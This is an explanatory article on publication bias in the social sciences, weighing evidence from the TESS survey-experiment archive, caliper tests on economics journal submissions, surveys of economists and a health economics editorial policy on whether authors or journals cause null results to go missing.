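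The choice of manuscript also affects the results of these experiments. Boudreau argues that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable papers than at ranking good ones. If so, a paper's result may sway reviewers mainly when the paper is good enough to publish but not obviously better than its competitors. Emerson's trial may have used such a paper, while many real submissions would be rejected whatever their results. If a null result lowered the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points for borderline papers only, and a quarter of submissions were borderline, the journal's overall acceptance rates for positive and null results would differ by just five points. The JAMA cohort was too small to reliably detect a gap of about that size.

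As Senn argued, authors could hide the rest of the reviewers' bias if orthopaedic surgeons expected reviewers like those in Emerson's study and sent the journal only their stronger papers with null results.

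## Survey experiments traced from grant to journal

A journal's records can't show whether authors hold back their weaker null papers, because those papers never reach the journal. To find out, researchers need a list of completed studies that started out at a similar standard, including those abandoned after completion. Social scientists have such a list for survey experiments.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to answer one of two or more versions of a questionnaire. In one study, some people read factual claims labeled as testimony, and others read the same claims without the label. The researcher expected testimony to be more persuasive, but the label made little difference to what people believed, which is a null result.

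### A grant programme with a complete archive

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) is an American programme that has run survey experiments for researchers since the early 2000s, with support from the National Science Foundation. Applicants submit a five-page proposal along with their exact treatments and questions. Two other scholars usually review it, and the programme's directors have accepted about 14% of all proposals. TESS hires a survey firm to put each successful applicant's questionnaire to a random sample of American adults, and the applicant receives the data rather than money.

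Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used the TESS archive to trace the studies the programme ran from 2002 to 2012. The archive lists every experiment, including those never written up. Reviewers approve each study before anyone knows the result, so even the abandoned ones had a question and a design that other scholars thought worth funding. One firm collected nearly all the data. TESS also requires enough participants for adequate power, so a null result is harder to dismiss as the product of a small sample. The studies that Cooper and colleagues followed in a psychology department lacked these safeguards, since many were class projects.

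### What happened to 221 studies

Franco and colleagues searched online for papers from all 249 studies in the archive and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies that they could not find in print. They excluded seven studies that had appeared as book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status they could not establish. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the study's hypotheses, null if the tests supported few or none, and mixed otherwise. They classified the results independently and agreed on about 90% of them.

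| Result | Studies | Written up | Published | Published, of those written up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 87 (96%) | 56 (62%) | 64% |
| Mixed | 82 | 72 (88%) | 40 (49%) | 56% |
| Null | 48 | 17 (35%) | 10 (21%) | 59% |

Authors never wrote up 65% of the studies with null results, compared with 4% of those with strong results. Among the studies they did write up, the result was not significantly related to whether the study was published.

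Studies with strong results were 2.7 times as likely as those with null results to be written up, but once written up, they were only 1.09 times as likely to be published. On the log scale, the write-up stage accounts for 92% of the gap in publication rates and later stages for 8%. The 1.09 ratio is based on only 17 null papers, and its rough 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 1.7. At 1.7, the later stages would account for about a third of the gap.

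Five of the ten published papers with null results appeared in journals that Franco and colleagues ranked as top-tier, compared with 21 of the 56 papers with strong results. The 21 studies whose result or fate was unknown could not have changed the main finding. Even if all of them had produced strong results that nobody wrote up, authors would still have written up 78% of the studies with strong results, more than twice the share for null results.

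### Submission and acceptance counted separately

Journals had rejected some of the written but unpublished papers, and others had never been submitted. Franco and colleagues could not separate the two groups, so their data do not show how much of the last 8% is due to journals.

Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, examined later TESS projects and found that researchers still left null results unwritten, though much less often than in the previous decade. The counts for each stage come from their working paper, *Knowledge Production Processes* (2023). In 2020 they surveyed people who had applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018, and received answers about 544 of 794 proposals (69%). TESS had funded 107 of these. Researchers reported whether the result for their main hypothesis was significant, and whether they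 had drafted a paper, submitted it and had it accepted by a journal or other peer-reviewed outlet.

| Stage, funded projects | Significant | Null | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written up | 56 of 61 (92%) | 33 of 46 (72%) | 1.28 | 49% |
| Submitted | 56 of 56 (100%) | 26 of 33 (79%) | 1.27 | 48% |
| Accepted | 46 of 56 (82%) | 21 of 26 (81%) | 1.02 | 3% |
| Whole path | 46 of 61 (75%) | 21 of 46 (46%) | 1.65 | 100% |

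Researchers' decisions about whether to write up their results and whether to submit the paper each account for nearly half of the gap, and journals' acceptance decisions account for about 3%. Researchers submitted every paper they wrote that had significant results, but did not submit seven of their 33 papers with null results.

"Accepted" here means that some outlet had taken the paper by 2020, even if others had rejected it first. This explains why the rates are around 80%, while the medical journals with submission cohorts accepted a quarter of their manuscripts or fewer. But the counts do not show whether papers with null results had to be submitted more times, and some of the unaccepted papers may still have been under review.

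The 3% estimate is sensitive to a few journal decisions. If journals had accepted 18 of the 26 null papers instead of 21, they would have accounted for about a quarter of the gap.

### Researchers who went ahead without the grant

The survey also covered applicants whom TESS had turned down. Researchers pursued 324 of 437 rejected projects anyway, mostly with cheaper samples. Of those who collected data, 64% recruited participants through online labour markets such as Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. For 268 projects, researchers had analysed the data by 2020 and also reported the outcome.

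| Stage, declined projects | Significant | Null | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written up | 148 of 171 (87%) | 57 of 97 (59%) | 1.47 | 84% |
| Submitted | 136 of 148 (92%) | 44 of 57 (77%) | 1.19 | 38% |
| Accepted | 98 of 136 (72%) | 35 of 44 (80%) | 0.91 | −21% |
| Whole path | 98 of 171 (57%) | 35 of 97 (36%) | 1.59 | 100% |

Submitted null papers were published slightly more often than submitted significant ones, so the journals' share is negative. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) A difference of seven percentage points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

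Moniz and colleagues go further in the working paper, suggesting that journals may favour null results from these projects. They cite the share of studies that were submitted but remained unpublished, which was 9% for null studies and 22% for significant ones, a statistically significant difference. But these are percentages of all the studies, including those that journals never received, and authors submitted far fewer of the null ones. Among submitted papers, 20% of the null ones and 28% of the significant ones remained unpublished, and that difference is not statistically significant.

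Combining the two groups gives a more precise estimate. Journals accepted 144 of 192 significant papers (75%) and 56 of 70 null ones (80%), a ratio of 0.94 with a rough 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.08. At the top of that range, journals would account for about 13% of the gap. The pooled medical submission cohorts were consistent with a considerably larger preference for significant papers, with a ratio of up to about 1.29.

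### Whether authors now write up more null results

In 2014, Franco and colleagues found that 65% of null studies were never written up. Among the later funded projects, the figure was 28%. Moniz and colleagues suggest that the widely noticed 2014 paper probably encouraged authors to write up null results, and that the open science movement also helped.

Some of this fall may come from a change in the categories. Franco and colleagues had a category for mixed results, while Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the main hypothesis was significant. One study in the mixed category tested whether a political candidate's race and skin colour affected votes. The researcher expected an effect on votes but found none, although race and skin colour did affect what white participants thought of the opponent's qualities. That researcher might well have answered no to the question Moniz and colleagues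 asked.

The working paper notes that the categories differ, but it compares its null group only with the earlier null group. Adding the earlier mixed studies to the null ones gives a different result.

| Group | Never written up | Published | Strong or significant studies' chance of publication, relative to this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012, null | 65% | 21% | 2.95 |
| 2002–2012, null and mixed | 32% | 38% | 1.60 |
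| Funded later, null | 28% | 46% | 1.65 |

The true improvement probably lies somewhere between almost nothing, if researchers would have described all the mixed studies as null, and the full apparent change, if they would have described them all as significant. Null results made up 43% of the later funded studies but only 22% of the earlier ones, which suggests that many studies that would once have been classed as mixed were later classed as null. If half of the mixed studies are counted as null, the unwritten share fell from about 40% to 28%, a modest improvement that could be due to chance with so few studies.

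### How reliable the classifications are

Both teams relied on researchers' own accounts of their results. Franco and colleagues did so deliberately, because they lacked the original proposals and often could not tell which of many possible comparisons the researchers had intended. They also thought an author's opinion of a result affected the decision to write it up more than someone else's analysis would.

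The researchers judged the results of written-up studies mainly from the papers, and those of unwritten ones from emails or the TESS website, which could bias the comparison. Suppose two scientists get the same disappointing data. One p-hacks and writes a paper that reports mixed or strong results, while the other gives up and reports by email that nothing worked. It would then look as if better results had led the first scientist to write a paper, when the results only looked better because of how the paper was written.

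Franco and colleagues found that their conclusions survived even drastic rates of misclassification. If, for example, 30 of the 159 written studies with strong or mixed results were really null, authors would still have written up only 60% of null studies, compared with 90% of the others. Those 30 null results would also have been lost through author selection, though by a different route, since TESS papers often leave out some of the outcomes measured.

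In the later survey, researchers applied their own standards of significance. Of those with funded projects and significant results, about 23% had used a threshold of 0.10 instead of 0.05, so some of their positive results would have counted as null at 0.05. Researchers who had abandoned a null study may also have been less willing to answer. Moniz and colleagues used archived data and publication searches to check a small random sample of the TESS studies whose authors had not replied, and found the same pattern.

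### Whether null studies were worse studies

Peer review at TESS ensures that proposals meet a similar standard, but researchers may later find from the data that participants misunderstood a question or that the treatment was too weak for them to notice. Such faults can produce a null result and are also a good reason not to publish it. Using the same survey firm removes some sources of error, but a treatment can still be too weak.

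Null results were still significantly less likely to be written up after Franco and colleagues adjusted for the researchers' publication records, their discipline and the date of the study. These adjustments deal with differences between researchers, but don't account for a single experiment that went wrong for an experienced researcher. Moniz and colleagues accept that journals might have rejected the withheld null studies if authors had submitted them.

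But faults in the null studies probably don't explain most of the gap. If they did, about half of the null studies that Franco and colleagues examined would have had a serious fault, even though reviewers had approved the design and a professional firm had collected the data. Authors who dropped their null studies mostly cited publication prospects rather than faults.

### Beyond survey experiments

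Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, count both TESS studies among the most direct evidence of selection in the social sciences, but caution that such evidence comes from narrow areas and may not generalise. Survey experiments test explicit hypotheses and are quick to run. A historian of voting behaviour who works with existing records has many more choices about what to analyse, and can drop a null result before it becomes a study.

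Franco and colleagues argued that publication bias is unlikely to be less severe elsewhere, because researchers who have worked to win a TESS grant have more reason to publish whatever they find. Daniele Fanelli, who studies publication bias, also thought they had very likely underestimated the problem, according to Scientific American's *Social Sciences Suffer from Severe Publication Bias*. The declined projects only partly support this. Their researchers were less likely to write up null results than those with grants (59% against 72%, a difference that could be due to chance), but the overall gap in publication was about the same.

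In *Beyond Publication Bias* (2026), Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues listed every hypothesis, about 5,000 in all, from 317 randomised trials that economists had entered in a public registry between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, an average of 42% of a trial's hypotheses had publicly available results, and 64% of those results were null. By contrast, null studies made up 9% of the published TESS studies that Franco and colleagues examined.

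The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because one counts hypotheses and the other counts studies. The average economics trial had 16 registered hypotheses, so a paper could report ten null results and still lead with a significant one. The high share of null results therefore does not rule out a strong preference for papers with a positive main finding.

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues sent randomly chosen authors a form that listed their hypotheses and any results already found, and asked them to fill the gaps. Authors explained why results were missing for 653 hypotheses from 48 studies. About half of these hypotheses had no result to report, because the intervention had failed or never taken place, or because nobody had collected the data. For another fifth, the authors had data but had not finished the analysis.

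The form and a similar version that offered research help also raised the share of hypotheses with available results by about six percentage points. The newly available results were null about as often as the earlier ones (68% against 64%), so there is no sign that authors had been selectively hiding null results. But this evidence comes from only 27 studies, and more than half of the "new" results had already been available but were hard to find.

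At TESS, a firm collects the data for every funded study, so failed fieldwork cannot explain why a result is missing. This makes the archive well suited to isolating the effect of a study's result on publication. In fields where researchers run their own trials, a large set of unpublished studies may include many that never produced a result.

### Whether expected rejection puts the cause with journals

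Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed emails from authors who had found null results and not written a paper. There were 31 such studies, so the emails probably cover most of them. Fifteen authors had given up because they believed null results had no chance of publication, even when they found the results interesting. One blamed "the discipline's strong preference for p < .05". Nine had lowered the study's priority and turned to other work. The other two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

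Those last two cases are the clearest examples of author selection. Each author had a null result from a large representative sample and positive results from a weaker one. Each published the positive results without separately reporting the null result, so no editor could have known that anything was missing.

The 15 are harder to interpret. Malhotra emailed authors to ask whether a paper existed and, if not, what the study had found, but did not ask for reasons, so these authors were not choosing from a list as Springer Nature's respondents were. They may still have preferred blaming their discipline to admitting that they had lost interest. If their answers are accurate, though, expected rejection explains more than half of the unwritten null studies. Had authors written up the same share of all 31, they would have written up about 73% of their null studies instead of 35%.

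Either way, the loss occurs at the authors' stage, but journals are the cause only if the authors were right about how journals treat null results. The belief that null results cannot be published was wrong as a generalization. Journals published ten of the 17 null papers that other TESS researchers wrote in the same period, nearly the same proportion as for papers with strong results. In the later survey, journals accepted about 80% of the null papers submitted. Moniz and colleagues conclude that a sizeable part of the file drawer probably comes from researchers misjudging how journals will respond.

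Senn's objection applies to this conclusion too. The null papers that were submitted may have had unusually interesting results, and the 15 may have judged their own chances correctly even if they exaggerated how hard null results are to publish in general. The counts give a rough idea of how much this matters. If researchers with grants had submitted null studies at the same rate as significant ones, journals would have received about 42 null papers instead of 26. The gap in publication would have nearly vanished if journals had accepted the extra 16 at the usual rate, and about half of it would have remained if they had accepted 40%. If they had rejected all 16, the gap would not have changed, and authors would have been right not to submit them.

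Gaebler and Goel's test, which combines submission and acceptance rates, helps only a little. It is inconclusive for funded projects, as it was for the Sydney cohort, because both rates were lower for null studies. For declined projects, authors submitted 45% of null studies and 80% of significant ones, and journals accepted a higher share of the null papers. Under the test's assumption, this means those authors were stricter with their null papers. But the difference in acceptance rates could be due to chance, and the assumption might not hold for research papers.

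According to Scientific American, Malhotra said that social scientists often blame editors and reviewers for rejecting null studies. The TESS counts show that outright rejection explains little of the gap, but they don't show how journals would have treated the studies that authors withheld. TESS keeps the data from its experiments, so other researchers could write up the abandoned null studies, submit them to journals and measure how many are accepted.

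## Statistical results in economics submissions and political science abstracts

Counts of whole studies miss the null results that authors leave out of their published papers. To find these, researchers either look for odd patterns in the test statistics of many papers or compare what a paper reports with what its authors measured.

### Bunching and the caliper test

Economists usually report an effect as an estimate with a standard error. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a z-statistic. A z-statistic of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and one of 1.645 to a p-value of 0.10. Economists treat the 0.10 threshold as a weaker level of significance and often mark it with a single star.

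These thresholds are only conventions, so if researchers reported every result, a graph of z-statistics from many papers should show no jump at them. An excess of results just past a threshold, called bunching, suggests that someone selected results for being significant.

Gerber and Malhotra's *Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?* (2008) introduced the caliper test for publication bias and applied it to two leading political science journals. The test counts the results in a narrow window around the significance threshold of 1.96, for example from 1.66 to 2.26. According to Replicability Index's *Caliper Test of Publication Bias*, about half should fall on each side if nobody has selected them. If the window contains 200 independent results, chance alone would put 120 or more of them above 1.96 only about three times in 1,000.

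Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, note that without further assumptions, bunching near the significance threshold generally cannot show whether authors or journals selected the results. Honest results can also bunch there if many true effects are about the size that produces such results.

The amount of bunching is also a poor guide to the amount of p-hacking. Some researchers try new analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05 and then stop, which leaves a jump at the threshold. Others run several analyses and report the lowest p-value, which shifts the whole distribution towards smaller p-values without creating a jump. Elliott and colleagues found this second kind much harder to detect. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves that detection can be impossible. If true effects vary smoothly enough, a field in which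 everyone reports the larger of two estimates produces exactly the same distribution of test statistics as a field with no p-hacking and larger effects.

### Test statistics at one economics journal

To find out whether bunching arises before or after submission, Brodeur and colleagues obtained the papers sent to the *Journal of Human Resources*, a selective journal of applied economics, from 2013 to 2018. Its editors had desk-rejected 2,365 papers, rejected 1,018 after review and accepted 223. The team randomly sampled 250 papers from each group of rejections, kept all the accepted ones, and then removed papers that used none of four standard designs for estimating causal effects. That left 171 desk-rejected papers, 210 rejected after review and 162 accepted. For the accepted papers, the team used both the first draft and the published version. From the main tables, they recorded 20,206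 test statistics for the effects each paper was about.

The z-statistics were already bunched when the papers arrived, so this journal's reviewers and editors could not have caused the pattern. They formed one hump below 1 and another around 1.96, much like those published in 25 leading economics journals, with slightly more bunching just past the 10% threshold. Authors had not removed all null results, though, since only about 42% of the statistics in the submitted papers were significant at the 5% level.

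Brodeur and colleagues then used the caliper test to compare groups of papers. Within a window around each threshold, they calculated how much more often one group's results fell on the significant side. The figures below are percentage-point differences with rough 95% confidence intervals, adjusted for the editor, the research design and the authors' characteristics.

| Groups compared | Just significant at 10% | Just significant at 5% |
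|---|---|---|
| Desk-rejected v sent to reviewers | +12 (3 to 21) | +2 (−7 to 11) |
| Weakly positive v negative review | +4 (−2 to 9) | +5 (−1 to 11) |
| Strongly positive v negative review | +5 (−4 to 13) | +8 (−2 to 18) |
| First v published draft of accepted papers | +1 (−6 to 8) | +3 (−5 to 10) |
| Accepted v all rejected | −1 (−9 to 7) | 0 (−8 to 8) |

Desk-rejected papers had more results that were just significant at the 10% level, but not at the 5% level. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that editors filter out false positives when they desk-reject papers. But a result with a p-value of 0.09 may well be real. Weaker papers may also contain more such results, so editors could have rejected those papers for other faults without noticing the p-values. In a narrower window around the 10% threshold, the difference shrank to about 8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

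Reviewers did the opposite, giving better recommendations to papers with results just significant at the 5% level. The evidence for this is only marginally significant, with p-values of about 0.09 and 0.10, but it is consistent with Emerson's randomised experiment with orthopaedic reviewers. Brodeur and colleagues recommend that editors tell reviewers to disregard statistical significance, as some health economics journals have done.

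Overall, accepted and rejected papers had similar amounts of bunching, but the comparison is not precise enough to rule out a moderate preference for significant results. If half of the near-threshold results in rejected papers were significant at the 5% level, the share in accepted papers could be anywhere from 42% to 58%. At 58%, the odds of acceptance would be about 1.4 times as high for just-significant results as for just-insignificant ones, which is close to the best estimate at JAMA.

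The sample also contains too few desk rejections. They made up 70% of the journal's rejections but only 45% of the sample's, and the weighting that Brodeur and colleagues describe does not correct for this. Desk-rejected papers had the most bunching at the 10% level, so rejected papers as a whole probably had somewhat more bunching there than the table shows.

### Preferences that the caliper test would miss

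A more basic limitation is that the caliper test uses only results close to a threshold. An editor who wanted strong evidence might much prefer a z-statistic of 4 to one of 0.5 but hardly distinguish between 1.9 and 2.0. Accepted and rejected papers would have similar counts just below and just above 1.96, even though the editor had rejected most of the clear null results.

In Faridani's formal example, an editor publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given the data, that the true effect exceeds some minimum. The published test statistics then look exactly like those of an honest field in which every effect exceeds that minimum. The study of the *Journal of Human Resources* is therefore good evidence that the journal did not strongly favour results for crossing a threshold, but much weaker evidence of how editors treated papers whose main result was clearly null.

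Brodeur and colleagues also traced the rejected papers, about 59% of which later appeared elsewhere. The papers that never appeared had more results just past the 5% threshold than those that did (10 points more, with an interval from 1 to 19). This does not fit the idea that submitted papers went unpublished because their results were null. But this comparison also leaves out papers that authors never submitted anywhere.

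### Earlier journals and rounded numbers

Economists usually try higher-ranked journals first, so some of these papers had already been through peer review elsewhere. Reviewers at an earlier journal might have asked for a different analysis, or authors might have reworked a null result after a rejection. Peer review could therefore have caused some of the bunching at submission.

Brodeur and colleagues answer that if higher-ranked journals preferred significant results, they would have kept the papers that had them, and too few such papers would have reached the *Journal of Human Resources*. This addresses which papers arrive but not how their authors had already revised them, and the team acknowledges that it could not observe earlier versions.

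Rounding creates a different problem. If a paper reports an estimate of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010, the z-statistic appears to be exactly 2, just above the 5% threshold. Before rounding, it could have been anything from 1.86 to 2.16. The data contained 232 z-statistics of exactly 2, of which 220 came from papers that marked significance with stars. Of those 220, 78 had one star or none, so the unrounded results were presumably not significant at the 5% level.

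The team tried to undo the rounding by replacing each figure with a random value from the range that would round to it. All but one of the p-hacking tests they had borrowed from Elliott and colleagues then found virtually no evidence of p-hacking. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) also found jumps in the distribution of p-values in fewer scientific disciplines after a similar correction. Rounding should distort comparisons between groups of papers less, because accepted and rejected papers both contain rounded numbers. The finding about desk rejection held up after the correction.

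A newer test makes it less likely that rounding explains all the bunching in economics. Faridani calculated the most that rounding could distort the test, then applied the test to 19,155 results from 641 articles in top economics journals. In all four research designs, it found distortions that neither chance nor rounding could explain. It found no distortion in 17,680 results from large medical trials, although it cannot detect some forms of selection. Both sets of results came from published work, so they do not show whether the distortion in economics arose before or after submission.

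### What economists reported doing

In early 2021, Brodeur and colleagues surveyed economists who had published in one of 25 leading journals in 2018. Of the 561 they invited, 143 completed the survey.

| Done at least once in the past five years | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped a study after finding null results | 30% |
| Held back a paper after finding null results | 27% |
| Reported only some of the outcomes explored | 46% |
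| Reported only some of the analyses or experiments | 45% |
| Expanded the sample or ran more experiments after analysing data | 26% |
| Changed the hypothesis to fit the results | 24% |
| Chose explanatory variables after seeing the results | 24% |
| Excluded or regrouped data after seeing the effect of doing so | 17% |

These are shares of people rather than studies, so they do not measure how many null results go unreported. Not every item on the list is misconduct, since no paper has room for every analysis. Respondents were not asked whether the outcomes they omitted were null. They may also have forgotten or played down things they were not proud of, so the true shares could be higher.

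Respondents rated the importance of statistical significance to editors and reviewers at 8 out of 10 on average. Each extra point was associated with a chance 8 percentage points higher of having stopped a study or withheld a paper after null results (p = 0.02). This is consistent with fear of rejection leading authors to drop null results, though researchers who had dropped studies might also have blamed journals afterwards to justify it.

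Brodeur and colleagues conclude that a large group of economists falsely believe that editors and reviewers strongly prefer significant results. Their data do not establish that the belief is false, because the caliper test provides little evidence about clear null results, the journal's reviewers seemed to favour significant results, and nobody reviewed the papers that authors withheld.

In the survey, economists with more publications were somewhat more likely to have dropped a null study. Brodeur and colleagues therefore suggested that better null papers are more likely to go missing, the opposite of Senn's argument that authors submit only their best null studies. If so, journals receive unusually weak null papers, and accepting them as often as other papers would favor them. But the estimate was imprecise, and productive researchers also run more studies, so they have more chances to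 drop at least one in five years.

### Outcomes missing from published survey experiments

The TESS archive allows a more direct check because it contains each study's full questionnaire. *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2015) compared these questionnaires with the articles political scientists published from the studies. About 30% of the articles reported fewer experimental conditions than the questionnaire contained, and roughly 60% reported fewer outcomes. About 80% left out at least one condition or outcome.

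One of their examples was an article Malhotra had co-written about how information on terrorist threats affects political attitudes. The questionnaire assigned people to one of four conditions and asked 11 questions after the treatment. The article reported two of the conditions and four of the questions.

Omissions like these make published p-values hard to interpret. If a treatment has no effect and a researcher tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 40%. A reader who sees only four of the outcomes would put that chance at 19%. Outcomes in the same survey tend to be related, which lowers both figures, but the reader will still underestimate the risk of a false positive.

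These counts do not show that authors left out outcomes because the results were null. Some questions are not meant to measure an effect. The terrorism study, for example, asked one question only of the group that received no information, so it could not have measured an effect. Authors may also save an outcome for another article or cut it to meet a word limit. Reviewers and editors may ask for cuts too, though the main tables of papers accepted at the *Journal of Human Resources* shrank only slightly between the first draft and publication, from an average of 31 test statistics to 28.

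Omissions are probably at least as common elsewhere in political science. TESS researchers know that their questionnaires will become public, and they asked an average of only 15 questions each. But according to the appendix to *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments*, a researcher using a large general survey may have hundreds of variables to choose from and can run many analyses without ever reporting them.

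### Null results in political science abstracts

To study what authors emphasise across political science, Briggs and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to classify 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 of the discipline's journals. On a test set of several hundred articles, the model missed fewer features than trained graduate students did. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% mentioned a significant finding in the abstract, 18% mentioned a null one, and only 1.7% mentioned null findings alone.

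| Statistical articles | Abstract mentions a null result | Abstract mentions only null results |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 1.7% |
| Top three journals | 19% | 2.3% |
| Experiments | 28% | 3.1% |
| Preregistered studies | 39% | 6.3% |
| Published 2010–2014 | 17% | 1.8% |
| Published 2020–2024 | 19% | 1.7% |

The share of null-only abstracts did not rise over the period, so any improvement among TESS researchers after 2014 has not visibly spread to the discipline. The share was higher among preregistered studies, but researchers who register their plans may already have been more willing to report null results. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* had the highest share of any journal, 13%. Its editors may be more open to null results, or authors may choose to send them there.

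To judge how many null results are missing, Briggs and colleagues estimated how many there should be. They assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true and, based on earlier research, that the average test has only 25% power. The expected share of null results is then

1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

If each study has five independent main tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, all five will be null in about 33% of studies (0.8⁵). Yet just 1.7% of abstracts report only null results. For that share to be so low, a study without a significant result must have only about a 3.8% chance of appearing with an abstract that mentions any of its findings. The chance is about 0.8% for each null result in such a study.

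Briggs and colleagues' model assumes that a significant result is always reported. On that assumption, a significant result is about 125 times as likely to be reported as a null result from a study with only null results. Under other assumptions they considered plausible, the ratio ranged from about 10 to 100 or more. Even in studies with at least one significant result, each null result had only about a 5% chance of being mentioned in the abstract.

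### Why the estimated ratio is so large

Among the earlier TESS studies, those with strong results were only about three times as likely to be published as those with null results. This figure differs from 125 partly because it compares whole studies, while the 125 compares single results. Under the same assumptions, a political science study with at least one significant result is still about 26 times as likely to be published as a study with none.

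The two estimates also start at different points. The TESS count begins with completed studies, while Briggs and colleagues' estimate covers everything from the first test to the printed abstract. Their estimate therefore includes null results that researchers abandoned before the work amounted to a study. It also combines the later decisions of authors, reviewers and editors, which the team says it cannot separate.

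Rewriting and emphasis widen the gap further. A TESS study counts as null if its main hypothesis failed, but its authors can still focus the abstract on a significant secondary finding. Franco and colleagues traced 106 TESS studies to publication, ten of them null. If the 106 abstracts resembled those of other political science experiments, 3.1% of which report only null results, about three would report only null results. Studies with strong results would then be about ten times as likely to be published as null studies were to be published with a plainly null abstract. The ratio would rise from three to ten without any more studies going unpublished. Authors write the abstracts, so most of this extra loss probably starts with them, though some may be following reviewers' advice or guessing what editors want.

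The rest depends heavily on assumptions about statistical power. Repeating the calculation with other values for power shows how many times more likely a study with at least one significant result would have to be to appear than a study with none.

| Assumed power | One main test | Five independent main tests |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 220 | about 26 |
| 50% | about 85 | about 5 |
| 80% | about 35 | about 0.5 |

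With 80% power and five independent tests, fewer than 1% of studies would have only null results. The 1.7% found in the journals would exceed that, so there would be no sign of selection against such studies. Briggs and colleagues, however, consider even 50% power implausibly high for political science. Tests within one study are also usually related, which moves the expected share of entirely null studies towards the first column. Strong selection is therefore likely in the discipline as a whole, but its size is uncertain. The TESS estimate doesn't depend on assumed power, because the null results can be counted in the archive.

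## What changed when journals promised to judge null results fairly

If authors drop null results because they expect rejection, a journal that becomes fairer should start to receive more of them, but not if authors drop them for other reasons. A reform that changes one side's behaviour can therefore test who causes the bias, provided that nothing else changes at the same time, though other things usually do.

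### A joint promise from health economics editors

In February 2015, the editors of eight health economics journals issued a joint policy on null results. Their *Editorial Statement on Negative Findings*, available from the American Society of Health Economists, encourages authors to submit well-designed studies whether or not they reject the null hypothesis. The editors hoped that authors would stop withholding null papers and searching for analyses that gave positive results. They also promised to remind reviewers of the policy, and *Health Economics* added a link to it in its letter to reviewers.

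Blanco-Perez and Brodeur (2019), in *Publication Bias and Editorial Statement on Negative Findings*, tested whether the promise had any effect. The *Economic Journal* published the study in 2020. They registered their plan before collecting data, then recorded the main test statistics from 230 articles in the five of the eight journals for which they could find submission and acceptance dates. For comparison, they used the *Journal of Public Economics*, which they had named in the plan, and *Labour Economics*, which they added later. Neither had signed the statement.

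| Share of tests significant at the 5% level | Five health journals | Two comparison journals |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted and published before the statement | 55.5% | 47.1% |
| Submitted before, published after | 43.2% | 53.8% |
| Submitted and published after | 43.9% | 53.0% |

The share of significant results fell by about 12 percentage points in the health journals and rose by about 6 in the comparison journals. If the share would otherwise have risen equally in the health journals, the statement lowered it by 18 points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 33).

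A third of that estimate comes from the rise in the comparison journals, which could easily be due to chance. The fall in the health journals alone has an interval of about 2 to 22 points. Blanco-Perez and Brodeur checked whether the two groups were already diverging before 2015 and found almost no difference in their trends. But the interval for that check runs from about −25 to +27 points, so the check doesn't rule out an earlier divergence as large as the effect.

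They counted tests rather than papers, and each health article contained about 55 tests. A paper with a positive main finding could have lowered the share of positive results by reporting more secondary null results. That would still be an improvement, but it would not mean the journals had accepted more papers whose main result was null.

### Immediate and delayed effects

Authors who submitted papers before February 2015 could not have chosen the journal because of the statement. A sudden change among these papers would therefore suggest that editors and reviewers were responsible, while a change only among later submissions would suggest that authors were.

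| Papers already at the journals | Papers submitted later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Authors drop null results for reasons unrelated to journals, or do not believe the promise |
| No change | More null results | Journals were already fair, but authors had expected bias |
| More null results | No further change | Journals had been biased, but authors did not respond when this eased |
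| More null results | Still more null results | Journals had been biased, and authors responded |

Editors could still be partly responsible for publication bias even if a fairer policy changed nothing at first. Senn argued that authors may have withheld exactly the null papers that editors would have rejected. If so, the policy would make little difference to the papers already under review.

Blanco-Perez and Brodeur's results look most like the last pattern. The share of significant tests dropped immediately, from 55.5% to 43.2%. It was 44% among papers submitted later in 2015 or in 2016, and 36% among those submitted from 2017. Blanco-Perez and Brodeur took the early drop as a sign that editors' preferences had changed. If so, the journals had previously been selecting against null results, which most of the medical submission cohorts could not detect.

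The early drop has other possible explanations. Authors were still revising many of these papers when the statement appeared, and may have felt free to put null results back in. The papers had also spent longer than average in review, because a slow paper is more likely to be under review on any given date. If papers with null results take longer to get through review, this group would contain more null results even without a new policy. The comparison journals should then show a similar drop. They don't, which counts against this explanation, but only about 750 of their tests belong to this group. An editor and an associate editor told Blanco-Perez and Brodeur that the statement had not changed how readily they desk-rejected papers. Any change in selection may therefore have come from reviewers, or from editors at a later stage.

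The delay before the second drop is easier to explain by authors' behavior. Authors with finished null papers could have submitted them within weeks, but the share barely moved in the first two years. Many null studies never become papers, so a promise from editors would first have to persuade researchers to write them up, or to start projects that might fail. Two co-editors guessed that they were receiving somewhat more null papers, but nobody counted submissions.

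To learn more about authors, Blanco-Perez and Brodeur collected 94 health economics working papers, which researchers circulate before a journal accepts them. The share of significant tests fell from about 44% in 2014 to 38% in 2018. Blanco-Perez and Brodeur had not planned this analysis. They also had no comparison group, and researchers elsewhere may have changed in the same years without any such promise, as those with TESS grants possibly did.

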